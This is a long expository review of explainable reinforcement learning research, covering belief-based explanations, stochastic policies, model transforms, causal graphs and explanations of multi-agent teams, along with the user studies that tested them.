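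> The agent could not see road A itself, but the traffic service reported a jam there. Given how often the service is wrong, the probability of a jam was 47%, and road A would have taken 24 minutes on average. Road B takes 14 minutes.

This explanation remains correct even if road A turns out to have been clear, unlike the explanation "there was a jam on A".

The 47% is the agent's *belief*, the probability it assigns to each hidden possibility given everything it has observed and done. A task of this kind is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) turned the parts of a POMDP into sentence templates and tested two of the templates on people. Participants worked online with a simulated robot that scouted buildings and reported whether each was safe, then decided whether to spend time putting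 on protective gear. One version of the robot was always right, and another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen. Some participants were given only the verdict, some were also given the robot's confidence as a percentage, and others were told what each sensor had detected.

The researchers analysed results from 140 people. With the faulty robot, participants made 71.9% of decisions correctly without an explanation, 91.9% with the confidence figure and 87.0% with the sensor readings. With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference. People who heard the confidence figure also reported understanding the faulty robot's decisions better, although they could not have learned from it that the camera was at fault. The figure was enough for deciding when to wear the gear, but someone repairing the robot would have needed the sensor readings.

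### Whether the agent needs to choose at random

Krajna and colleagues describe deterministic policies as suboptimal under partial observability, and want explanations to warn of the lost performance. Whether they are right depends on the agent's memory. In a version of a well-known puzzle from game theory, a driver passes two junctions that look identical, and has to go straight on at the first and turn at the second. An agent that reacts only to what it currently sees must follow the same rule at both. If it always turns, it leaves the road too early, and if it never turns, it goes too far. If it turns with probability $q$, it succeeds with probability $(1-q)q$, which is at most 1/4, so choosing at random is better than any fixed choice. But an agent that remembers the first junction can go straight on once and then turn, which succeeds every time without randomness.

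Sinha and Mahajan (2024) show in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that any agent that remembers everything it has observed and done can do as well with a deterministic policy as with a random one. Choosing at random at every step is then equivalent to drawing one complete deterministic plan at the start, and the average result of several plans cannot beat the best of them. Without full memory, randomness can help. In one of their examples, the agent observes nothing, and the best rule that stays the same at every step takes one of two actions with a probability of about 0.39. But if the rule can depend on the time step, some deterministic rule does as well as any random one that uses the same memory.

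Other results narrow the exception further. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent without memory needs randomness only where one observation could come from several states. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on how often random policies do better, even for these agents. The claim by Krajna and colleagues is therefore false for an agent with full memory and true for some agents without it. When the agent at the two junctions fails, the explanation should name its lack of memory as the cause, since adding memory would solve the problem completely.

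Full memory is often impractical, though. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), computing the best policy from beliefs is PSPACE-hard for a limited number of steps, which in practice makes large problems infeasible. For an endless task the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Sinha and Mahajan add that calculating a belief requires a full model of the environment, which an agent that learns without a model does not have. Such agents often keep a short record of recent observations instead. Such an agent might also take B after a report of a jam, but it would not have computed the 47%, so anyone who included that figure in an explanation would have to present it as their own calculation.

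### A second driver

Now suppose another driver has to make the same trip, and neither can see the other's choice in advance. Road A takes 10 minutes for a driver who has it alone and 16 if both use it. Road B takes 14 in either case. These are the agent's travel times:

| | Other driver takes A | Other driver takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes A | 16 | 10 |
| Agent takes B | 14 | 14 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the other driver takes A. The agent expects the same time on both roads when

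$$10(1-q) + 16q = 14, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If $q$ is below 2/3, the agent should always take A, and if it is above 2/3, always B. The agent can mix the two without lengthening its expected journey only when $q$ is exactly 2/3. The same holds for the other driver, so it is an *equilibrium* for each to take A with probability 2/3, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. Both then expect a journey of 14 minutes.

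There are two other equilibria, in which one driver always takes A and the other always takes B. The drivers then average only 12 minutes, but they would need some way to settle who gets the faster road. If they chose one after the other, the first would take A and the second would see this and take B, so neither would need to randomise. Krajna and colleagues also distinguish simultaneous choices from turn-based games such as chess.

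Suppose the agent randomises and the draw gives A. A driver who asks "why A and not B?" cannot get a reason from the travel times, because the agent expected 14 minutes on both roads. As with any stochastic policy, only the probability has an explanation:

> The agent chooses at random, taking road A two-thirds of the time. At that rate, the other driver cannot gain by preferring either road. On this trip, the agent drew road A.

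The agent's probability of taking road A depends on the other driver's travel times, not the agent's own. If road B took the other driver 12 minutes instead of 14, the agent would have to take A with probability 1/3, half as often as before, to leave that driver indifferent between the roads. The agent's own travel times would be unchanged, so an explanation of its new behaviour would have to include the other driver's times.

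A few trips can also mislead an observer. The agent will take A on three trips in a row with probability 8/27, or about 30%, and the observer might conclude that it always takes A. Krajna and colleagues therefore want explanations of a stochastic policy to deal with small samples.

Choice probabilities do not always mean that someone is choosing at random. Traffic engineers also describe drivers' choices by probabilities, but *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) interprets these as drivers' errors in judging travel times, or as reasons the model leaves out, such as comfort or scenery. If two-thirds of commuters take road A, each may have a reason that an interviewer could discover, whereas the agent that draws its route at random has no further reason for the route it draws.

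In Krajna and colleagues' example, a hostile rival can lengthen one road at each step. Suppose roads A and B normally take 10 and 14 minutes, and the rival adds 6 minutes to one of them. A rival that can predict the agent's choice will always delay that road, so the best predictable choice is A, which takes 16 minutes. An agent that picks between the roads at random, with equal probability, averages 15 minutes whichever road the rival delays. The best deterministic policy is therefore a minute slower here, and a better memory would not close the gap. To explain the random choice, Krajna and colleagues suggest simulations against an ideal opponent or an accurate model of a weaker one. They hold that chance events need no explanation of their own, but that another agent's actions do to some extent.

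### Three demands on an honest explanation

Krajna and colleagues use the examples to illustrate that an explanation should describe the future consequences of a decision, take attitudes to risk into account, and state the limits of the agent's knowledge and computation.

The first demand requires proactive explanations. Krajna and colleagues accept a reactive one, such as "the traffic service reported a jam", only in familiar situations or when the consequences are immediate. A proactive explanation requires a way to predict the future. A separate model of the environment can show where different decisions would lead, but it takes more computation than a more limited model with the agent's policy built in.

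*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that controls traffic lights. The program samples the agent's likely actions, simulates the results and repeats this for three decisions, or 15 seconds. It then compares the most likely future with an alternative and advises a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene. In one test, a stationary vehicle blocked a lane beyond the range of the sensors. Two decisions later, the program advised the operator to intervene, while a method that scored the agent's current inputs did not flag the growing queue.

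However, the simulated futures rely on the same sensor readings as the agent, so the lane seemed to have light traffic in all of them. The operator received a warning but could not tell from it that a vehicle was blocking the lane. Fifty decisions later, with the lane still blocked, the program advised trusting the agent. These two examples do not show that the blockage caused the first warning. A proactive explanation can miss what the agent misses, which is a good reason to combine the first demand with the third.

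The demand about risk is a criticism of common practice. Most researchers assume that everyone is risk-neutral, like the agent that minimises average travel time, because this case is the easiest to compute. To serve people who are not risk-neutral, engineers would have to prepare policies for several risk attitudes in advance or adjust the policy to each user.

The third demand is partly a defence against dishonesty. Krajna and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan on the basis of illegally obtained information and gives the customer a plausible, lawful reason instead. A navigation company could send drivers past a paying client's shop and say it was avoiding a delay on another road. Admitting limits does not prevent this by itself, since the company could falsely claim that its program had failed to find the better route. To check the company's explanation, an outsider would need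 to know what information the program had and how it searched.

The examples give this demand little support. The agent always solves its problem exactly, so Krajna and colleagues repeatedly conclude that there are no computational limits to report. They present this as a starting point and leave approximate methods, which nearly all trained agents use, to later work. They also give only six of the eight combinations of their three variables, though they say they cover them all. One of the missing combinations is a single agent with a random policy in a deterministic environment, which describes the driver at the two identical junctions.

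They argue by example, and they show convincingly that some explanations are false or incomplete in certain environments, such as "A is faster" when jams are possible. But they did not test any of the proposed explanations on users, so they cannot show that people would understand a chart of travel times or make better decisions with one. Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025), in *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, provide some evidence from a related task. They showed 800 people simulated rides in an automated car, with or without explanations drawn from its planning system. The explanations significantly reduced participants' sense of misunderstanding compared with a display alone. Trust rose significantly only in narrower groups, such as people over 60 who had used driver-assistance features before and did not already distrust them.

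## Explaining surprising behaviour through a model of the environment

People often want an explanation because an agent has done something they did not expect. Someone who has overlooked cell A in the five-by-five grid expects the agent below B to go north, but it goes west. If an engineer turns A into an ordinary cell and retrains the agent, it goes north, so A explains the surprise. Such explanations need a *model of the environment*, a description of the agent's world that a program can run forward or change. If the model is wrong, the explanation may be wrong too.

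The simplest way to use a model is to simulate the consequences of actions, as van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) propose in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. A user might ask why the agent doesn't go right to the wall and then up. The program raises the Q-values of those actions, so that a simulated agent follows the user's proposal at first and gradually returns to its own policy. It also simulates the original policy and reports consequences that occur in only one of the two simulations, such as landing in a trap. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to those of a single action, but the survey did not test whether the explanations helped anyone understand the agent better.

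Comparing consequences can leave the user to guess the cause. For example, if a simulated taxi stops halfway to its destination, the user still has to work out that it ran out of fuel.

### Changing the task until the expected behaviour appears

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) search directly for the cause of surprising behaviour. The *actor* is the reinforcement learning agent. The *observer* expects the actor to take particular actions in some states, but the actor does something else. The *explainer* has a possibly incomplete model of the environment and a list of permitted changes to it, called *transforms*. It makes a change, has the actor learn the altered task, and checks whether the expected behaviour appears. If it does, the change is the explanation; otherwise, the explainer tries another change or a combination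 of several.

The main example is a taxi in a small grid with walls. Every action has a small penalty, and delivering the passenger earns a large reward. The observer expects the taxi to drive straight to the passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The explainer removes the walls and retrains the taxi, which still makes the detour, so the walls are not the reason. The explainer then lets the taxi move without fuel and retrains it. This time the taxi drives straight to the passenger. The taxi had been going to a filling station first, and the observer apparently did not know that it needed fuel.

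The example has no numbers, so suppose each action subtracts 1 from the total reward, a delivery adds 30, and the taxi has fuel for six moves. The passenger is four moves away, and the destination is five moves beyond the passenger. The station is two moves from the taxi and six from the passenger. Without the walls, the destination would be three moves from the passenger instead of five.

| Task | Best first destination | Moves | Other actions | Total reward |
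|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Station | 13 | 3 | 14 |
| No walls | Station | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| No need for fuel | Passenger | 9 | 2 | 19 |

Removing the walls shortens the journey, but the direct route still takes seven moves and the taxi has fuel for six. Only the change to the fuel rule alters what the taxi does first.

To state the test precisely, let $\tilde{\pi}$ be the observer's expectation, which may cover only some states, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that the actor learns in the altered task. The explainer needs

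$$\pi'(\phi(s)) = \psi(\tilde{\pi}(s))$$

for every state $s$ that the expectation covers. The function $\phi$ matches each original state with its counterpart in the altered task, and $\psi$ does the same for actions. If the explainer deletes the fuel level from the model, for instance, $\phi$ sends all states that differ only in fuel to a single state. Among the changes that pass the test, the explainer looks for the one that leaves the task most like the original. Finkelstein and colleagues measure this by counting the individual changes.

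They used five types of change in their experiments, and each corresponds to something that an observer might not know:

| Change to the model | What the observer may have missed |
|---|---|
| Merge states that differ only in one feature | The feature, such as the fuel level |
| Give each action only its most likely result | That actions can go wrong |
| Let the agent choose among an action's possible results | That chance decides the result |
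| Drop a condition that an action requires | The condition, such as having fuel |
| Stop actions from making true facts false | A side effect |

The second type would remove the jams from road A in the route-finding example. In Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent can slip and end the task, it would remove the slipping. If the agent then took the path the observer expected, the risk of slipping would explain its original path.

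The search takes a lot of computation because the actor has to learn a new policy for every altered task. With 20 possible changes, there are 1,350 sets of one to three. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore start each round of training from the previous policy and first update the states nearest the change. They also test changes in groups. If removing all the walls makes no difference, the explainer does not try removing them one by one, although this shortcut can miss the smallest explanation.

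### What the experiments measured

Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method in 12 environments, two of them with several agents, and trained the agents for 600,000 to a million episodes in each. A full search matched the observer's expectations best, but in a planning puzzle called Triangle Tireworld it took more than seven times as long as a search with all the shortcuts. The faster search scored at least 84% in every single-agent environment. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper defines the score in two ways, as the share of states in which the actor did what the observer expected and as the share of problems for which the search found a suitable policy. With several agents, the shortcuts lowered the score by up to 10%.

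The observer was a planning program, and no people took part. The program computed the best behaviour from a description with something missing, such as the walls or the need for fuel. The list of changes contained much the same kinds of omission, which favoured the method. A human passenger might expect a different route because they misjudged a distance or believed that taxis always collect passengers first, and no change on the list would represent that belief. Finkelstein and colleagues also leave turning model changes into verbal explanations for later work.

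A change that produces the expected action doesn't necessarily show what the observer had overlooked. In the five-by-five grid, the agent below B goes north after either of two single changes to the rewards. A can become an ordinary cell, or the reward at B can rise from 5 to 6. The first change would help an observer who had missed A, while the second would help one who had misread the number at B. The explainer cannot choose between them from the expected action alone, so it would have to ask the observer.

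The test can also reject a good explanation if two moves are equally good and the retrained agent picks the one the observer did not expect. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that they require a full match and suggest looser criteria for future work. The method best suits developers, who, unlike a passenger in a moving taxi, have a simulator, the training algorithm and time to retrain the agent.

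### Causal chains in StarCraft II

Researchers can use a causal model to answer a question without retraining the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early version, the *action influence model*. It is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each arrow is labelled with the action that makes the effect happen. The variables at the ends of the chains represent the agent's rewards.

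The main example is an agent that plays a version of the strategy game StarCraft II reduced to four actions and nine variables. The agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train soldiers called marines, or attack. The numbers of depots and barracks both affect the size of the army, but only when the agent trains marines. The size of the army affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.

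To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. The chain runs from depots to army size to destroyed units and buildings. Long chains would overwhelm people, so the program keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. The shortened explanation gives the immediate reason for the action and its goal.

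A "why not" answer compares the real chain with an imagined one. Suppose the agent has one depot and two barracks, builds another depot, and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The program works out when barracks would have been the better choice, and finds that the agent would have needed three depots. It keeps only the difference between the two cases, which is one depot versus three. The printed answer is that a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It doesn't mention that the agent would have needed three depots, which is the most useful part of the comparison.

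Madumal and colleagues drew the arrows from cause to effect by hand, and the program learned only the strength of each effect, by fitting a regression to records of the agent's training. They tested the model by using it to predict the agent's next action in six environments. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% for a two-legged walking robot, whose continuous actions the model could not represent well.

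They also split 120 people equally into four groups. Participants watched five clips of the StarCraft II agent, and those in the groups with explanations could ask why it had or had not taken an action. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16.

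| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.90 |
| Causal chains with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the basic causal chains predicted the agent's actions significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). Those given the more detailed version did not do significantly better than either group. When Madumal and colleagues stopped giving credit for "I don't know", the scores corresponded to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal chains and 4.2 without an explanation, a modest gain. Although participants with causal chains made better predictions, they did not report significantly better understanding or trust the agent significantly more.

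*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, identifies a deeper problem. The equations in an action influence model describe the environment, not the agent's policy, so they show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. A badly trained agent could build a depot for no good reason, and the explanation would still sound sensible. The paper adds a small decision tree as a surrogate for the policy, and a network that predicts which later action the current one makes possible. For example, the agent might train marines so that it can attack.

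They tested this version on 90 people in three game scenarios. In the scenario where participants had to help the agent, they chose correctly 81% of the time with the new explanations, 50% with the original causal chains and 46% with none. The new explanations did not do significantly better than the original ones in the other two scenarios. The original chains beat no explanation in only one scenario, and only one of the two statistical tests confirmed that result. The evidence for the original action influence model is therefore weaker than its first study suggests.

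### Learning the graph from recorded play

Later researchers tried to avoid drawing the graph by hand. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) test every possible arrow on recorded play and keep it if the first variable still helps to predict the second when all the others are known. A neural network then estimates which arrows matter for each action. In an artificial environment full of misleading correlations, this procedure identified causal dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the network without the tests. The agent can also train on the same model, so the explanation is more closely tied to what the agent learned from.

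Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, go further and remove the actions from the arrows. They argue that attaching an action to every arrow reveals little in a game with many units. For instance, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base appears whenever the units attack the base, which anyone watching can already see. Their graphs connect quantities that experts consider strategically important. In MicroRTS, a simple strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid, these are the numbers of each type of unit on the blue and red sides.

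CausalXRL considers each pair of quantities in turn. To test whether quantity $j$ affects quantity $i$, it fits a model $f_i$ that predicts the next change in $i$ from $j$ and all the other quantities, written $x$. It then calculates

$$\tau = f_i(j = 1,\, x) - f_i(j = 0,\, x)$$

The quantities are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model is a sum of many small decision trees and produces a range of estimates for $\tau$. CausalXRL draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates lie on one side of zero. It builds a global graph of the agent's strategy from all the recorded play. It can also build a local graph for one moment in a game, with a strength for each arrow.

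In one such moment, the red side was producing a powerful unit called a Heavy while blue was building a barracks. The local graph had arrows from blue barracks to more blue Ranged units, which attack from a distance, and from blue Ranged units to fewer red Heavies. Blue then produced a Ranged unit that destroyed a Heavy. The graph also predicted that blue Heavies would reduce the number of red ones. When Zhang and colleagues simulated blue producing a Heavy instead, it did destroy a red one.

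Zhang and colleagues also used local graphs to predict trained agents' actions in four environments. They compared the accuracy with that of an ordinary decision tree, and the time needed to build the global graph with that of FCI, an established causal discovery algorithm:

| Environment | Variables | Accuracy: decision tree | Accuracy: CausalXRL | Time: FCI | Time: CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
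| CartPole | 4 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 85.1% | 88.7% | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 88.3% | 90.2% | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 80.3% | 86.0% | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

CausalXRL is clearly faster, and it predicts better in all but the simplest environment. However, the test included only situations where the graph contained at least one cause of the action. The graphs in the test also included the agent's actions as variables, unlike the graphs of unit counts meant for people. Accurate prediction does not show that the arrows are causal, since a correlation can predict an action just as well. Zhang and colleagues did not compare CausalXRL with action influence models, saying that the two explain different things.

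Eight experienced players of strategy games then tried the system. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with local graphs, and four out of eight when they had earlier game states and scores for each feature instead. Eight people are too few for a statistical conclusion, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The questions may also have suited the graphs. In one, participants had to predict which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more Heavies, which they could probably do by following an arrow.

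### When the model is wrong

An explainer can find only causes that its model contains. If the model of the taxi's world had no fuel in it, the explainer could not identify the taxi's need for fuel. A developer can catch this error by training an agent in the unaltered model. That agent would drive straight to the passenger, and the difference from the real taxi's route would show that the model was missing something. The check would not catch a missing detail that affects only later journeys.

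Learning the model from data removes some human errors but introduces other kinds of error. Yu and colleagues found no arrow from workers to money in their StarCraft II graph, although human players know that workers collect the minerals that pay for everything else. They attribute the missing arrow to the agent's behaviour, because it had rarely tried building more workers and so produced too little evidence of the effect. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* presents a method that shows users the situation in which the agent would have done what they expected. This method has a similar limit because it learns from the same experience as the agent.

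CausalXRL has similar gaps. In MicroRTS, only a base can produce workers and only a barracks can produce Heavies. Yet when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for drawing an arrow from 90% to their standard 95%, the arrows from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavies disappeared. If a side has exactly one base in nearly every recorded state, the data cannot show what a second one would do. A reader of the graph therefore cannot tell whether a missing arrow means that there is no effect or only that the agent's play never revealed it.

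Some arrows that do appear depend on the threshold. The graph for MicroRTS contained a loop in which more blue Heavies led to fewer blue Ranged units, and more blue Ranged units led to fewer blue Heavies. The loop confused one of the eight experts until the experimenter explained it as a trade-off in production. In the global graph, both arrows disappear at a threshold of 99%. The trade-off is a plausible explanation, but people can also find plausible explanations for chance patterns.

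CausalXRL also assumes that its variables include everything that influences both a cause and its effect. Unit counts leave out the units' positions and damage. An enemy attack close to the base might kill workers and also lead the agent to build Ranged units. The graph could then show Ranged units reducing the number of workers, when the attack caused both. Although nobody draws the arrows by hand, the quality of the graph still depends on human judgement because experts choose the variables.

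Even a model with correct probabilities doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, and a patient takes the first and dies. The second drug would also have failed if both drugs cure the same patients, but it would have worked if each drug cures exactly the patients the other doesn't. Both possibilities fit the same Markov decision process, so the probability that the second drug would have worked could be anything from 0 to 1.

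Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, address both this problem and errors in the probabilities. They estimate a range for each probability from data, then calculate which answers are possible under any causal model that fits. Two added assumptions narrow the results, one of which is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the imagined case. They then search for the fewest changes of action that would have reached a target even in the worst case. In one example, a path through a grid ended in a fire. Changing one action was enough to avoid the fire most of the time, but reaching the goal required two changes.

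They compared this approach with the common practice of assuming a single causal model. In Frozen Lake, their policies earned an average of 34.6 in the worst case, almost the same as the 34.7 achieved with exact probabilities. Policies based on the single assumed model averaged −4.8. That model also often underestimated how many actions would have had to change, so someone who relied on it might wrongly say that one different decision would have prevented a failure.

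Their guarantee still depends on the engineers knowing which states can follow which, so it would not reveal a missing fuel rule. The people who receive explanations may be better placed to notice such errors. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) describes an earlier method that finds the conditions a user did not know about and expresses them in the user's own terms. It lists as an advantage that users can sometimes correct the model. Any StarCraft II player could have corrected Yu and colleagues' program about the workers, provided the explanation included the graph.

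## A team of agents that must coordinate

In a team, one agent often acts as it does because of what another agent is doing. A robot may stand still beside an injured person because the rescue takes two robots and the second is still putting out a fire. An explanation of the first robot's policy alone would miss that reason. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, try to recover such reasons from records of trained teams at work.

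### Why separate records are not enough

Under *decentralised execution*, each agent has its own policy and acts only on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives the standard model, where several agents act in parallel on partial views of the world and share one reward. Such a team always has a best joint policy that involves no randomness, whereas a driver with a hostile rival may need to act randomly. Common training methods still produce stochastic policies, so the same team may do its tasks in a different order each time.

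The agents also have no shared clock. Each robot's record gives the order of its own tasks, but not whether it finished a task before or after another robot finished a different one. Only a joint task links the timing of two records, because Boggess and colleagues assume that all the robots involved complete it at the same moment.

Suppose three robots search a building, and the rescue needs robots 1 and 2 together:

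| Robot | Its tasks, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Put out the fire, rescue the victim |
| 2 | Rescue the victim, check the stairs |
| 3 | Remove the obstacle |

Robot 2's list begins with the rescue and omits the fire. To see that the fire could have delayed robot 2, a reader has to notice that the rescue is also on robot 1's list and then check what robot 1 did before it. This is easy with three robots and four tasks, but much harder with nine robots.

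### Combining the records

The method combines the lists into a *Hasse diagram*, a graph in which each point is a task and arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones. The program starts with robot 1 and draws arrows from the start to the fire and from the fire to the rescue. Robot 2's first task is already in the graph, so the program adds robot 2's name to it, then draws arrows from the start to the rescue and from the rescue to the stairs. Robot 3 adds an arrow from the start to the obstacle. Finally, the program deletes arrows that add nothing. The one from the start to the rescue goes, because the path through the fire already puts the rescue after the start. This leaves two branches:

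$$\text{start} \to \text{fire (1)} \to \text{rescue (1, 2)} \to \text{stairs (2)}$$

$$\text{start} \to \text{obstacle (3)}$$

The diagram shows that the fire was out before robot 2 checked the stairs, although no robot did both tasks. No path connects removing the obstacle to the other tasks, so robot 3 could have removed it before the fire was out, after the stairs were checked, or at either of two points in between. A single timeline would have to show one of these four orders without evidence for it.

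Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes each robot's full sequence of tasks and never reverses their order. The proof covers only the order of tasks in one recorded episode, not the reasons for it. The arrow would be the same whether robot 1 went to the fire first because the flames blocked the way to the victim or only because the fire was nearer. The diagram also has no durations. It shows that robot 2 could not have finished the rescue before the fire was out, but not whether robot 2 waited ten minutes or arrived just in time.

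### Answering when, why not and what

To answer a question such as "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?", the program uses diagrams from many simulated episodes. It first uses task knowledge supplied by people to select the facts that could matter, such as whether the fire is out. It then finds the rescue in each diagram and checks which tasks are known to come before or after it. The order of the obstacle task relative to the rescue is unknown, so the program marks that task as uncertain. It counts uncertain tasks as done to avoid overlooking a possible requirement.

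The program then looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the points where robots 1 and 2 made the rescue from all other points. It does this with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas. A sentence template turns the result into words, with "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones:

Robots 1 and 2 can rescue the victim only if both take part and the fire is out. Robot 3 may also need to remove the obstacle.

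For a "why not" question, the user describes a situation in which the task did not happen, such as one where only the obstacle is gone. The program compares this situation with the successful rescues and reports what was missing, which here is the removal of the fire. For a "what" question, such as what the robots do after the rescue, the program lists the tasks that come directly afterwards in the diagrams as certain and the unordered tasks as possible. Here, the stairs task is certain and the obstacle task is possible.

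The words "may" and "must" can suggest more than the records support. "May" means only that the order is unknown, so the obstacle could be at the far end of the building and have nothing to do with the rescue. "Must" reflects only what happened in the simulated episodes. If robot 1 always went to the fire first, the fire could appear as a requirement even if the rescue didn't depend on it. In "what" answers, the program pools the next tasks from all the diagrams, so a task that directly followed the rescue in one episode out of 100 is listed with the certain ones. An operator cannot tell from the answer how likely each task is.

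An engineer could test whether the fire mattered by simulating the mission without it. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines such simulations with a language model that writes the explanation. The method raised perceived correctness by at least 7.7% over the alternatives, but another language model judged the correctness.

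### What a single-agent explanation leaves out

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a clear example of the omission. It studied teams under central control, where one joint policy chooses every agent's action. In the example, a team has a drone and two ground robots, and rescuing a victim requires the drone and either ground robot. The explanation from a method designed for single agents was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and that robot does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant, and the explanation omits the need for a ground robot.

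The improved method considers only combinations of actions that satisfy the cooperation rule, so its answers include the second robot. The drone and one of the ground robots must both detect the victim. However, the researchers gave the program that rule. If engineers left out a requirement, the answer would not show it, as with a taxi model that leaves out fuel.

### The computational tests

For decentralised teams, Boggess and colleagues used four grid environments: search and rescue, collecting food, moving goods in a warehouse, and holding doors open for other agents. Agents saw one cell in each direction, or up to four in the door task. No existing method summarised or explained such teams, so the researchers built a baseline by applying single-agent methods to each agent separately. These are the results for the largest version of each environment, where agents shared experience during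 training:

| Environment | Agents, tasks | Points in summary: new | Points in summary: baseline | Conditions in "when" answer: new | Conditions in "when" answer: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9, 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 certain, 2 possible | 54 |
| Food collection | 9, 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 certain, 11 possible | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4, 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 certain, 153 possible | 267 |
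| Doors | 7, 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 certain, 3 possible | 20 |

Both methods took less than a second. Agents trained independently gave similar results, although two environments had to be smaller because training did not converge in the largest versions.

The comparison of summaries favors the new method because each diagram covers only one episode, whereas the baseline covers all 100. Each diagram has one point per task plus one for the start. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, and showing them all would take 800 points, more than the baseline's 534. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing users a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but here no diagram occurred twice. They point out that the 100 diagrams have only six different arrow counts, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can order the tasks quite differently.

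The "when" answers are a fairer comparison, and they are clearly shorter in three of the environments. The warehouse answer accurately reflects how little of the order can be learned from the records, which the researchers attribute to highly asynchronous work. But no operator could use its list of 153 things that may be necessary.

Size and speed also don't show whether a summary contains what made the team succeed. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MEASE* for a different method, which condenses a team's actions into a short timetable. They had four simulated tanks follow the timetable instead of their trained policy. The tanks won 93.2% of battles, compared with 93.7% under the policy, but only 19.8% when the researchers removed the step in which the tanks spread out. This is strong evidence of fidelity in that scenario, but it varied little between runs, which makes a fixed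 script more likely to work. A timetable also doesn't show which tank's action depended on another's.

### The two user studies

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people (average age 22.6) and the answers to questions on 21 people (average age 24). They recruited both groups through university mailing lists and paid bonuses for correct answers. Each participant answered six questions with the new method and six with the baseline, and half of them used the new method first.

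For each of the three most frequent plans, participants in the summary study saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order, instead of the Hasse diagrams. The baseline was a set of flowcharts, one per robot, with each robot's most likely sequence highlighted. Participants answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another.

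Participants answered an average of 4.25 of the six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01, d = 0.96). The 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated from these figures, is about 0.6 to 1.7 questions. Boggess and colleagues note that the flowcharts can mislead, because each robot's most likely sequence may not belong to the team's most likely plan. Suppose robot 1 starts with the fire in 60% of episodes and robot 2 starts with the stairs in 70%. Both may happen in only 30% of episodes, while in 40% robot 2 starts with the stairs and robot 1 somewhere else.

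The explanation study used a search-and-rescue mission with four robots and four tasks. Participants read an explanation and predicted what the robots would do, with two questions of each type per method. The new explanations led to significantly more correct answers for all three types:

| Question type | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| When | 2.16 |
| Why not | 2.96 |
| What | 2.69 |

These values are very large by the standards of psychology, but they match a measure, described in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, that divides the average change by how much the change varies between people. A large value can therefore mean that nearly everyone improved by a similar amount. If the researchers marked each answer right or wrong, effects of this size imply an average gain of at least 0.8 out of two questions.

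The questions also suited the new method. One asked participants to select every task that could come next. The new explanation listed both certain and possible tasks, while the baseline listed only those it treated as certain, so it could leave out part of the answer. The study shows that the baseline omits information about the team and that people can use this information without taking longer to answer, but not that an operator would direct a team better.

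### Better answers without better ratings

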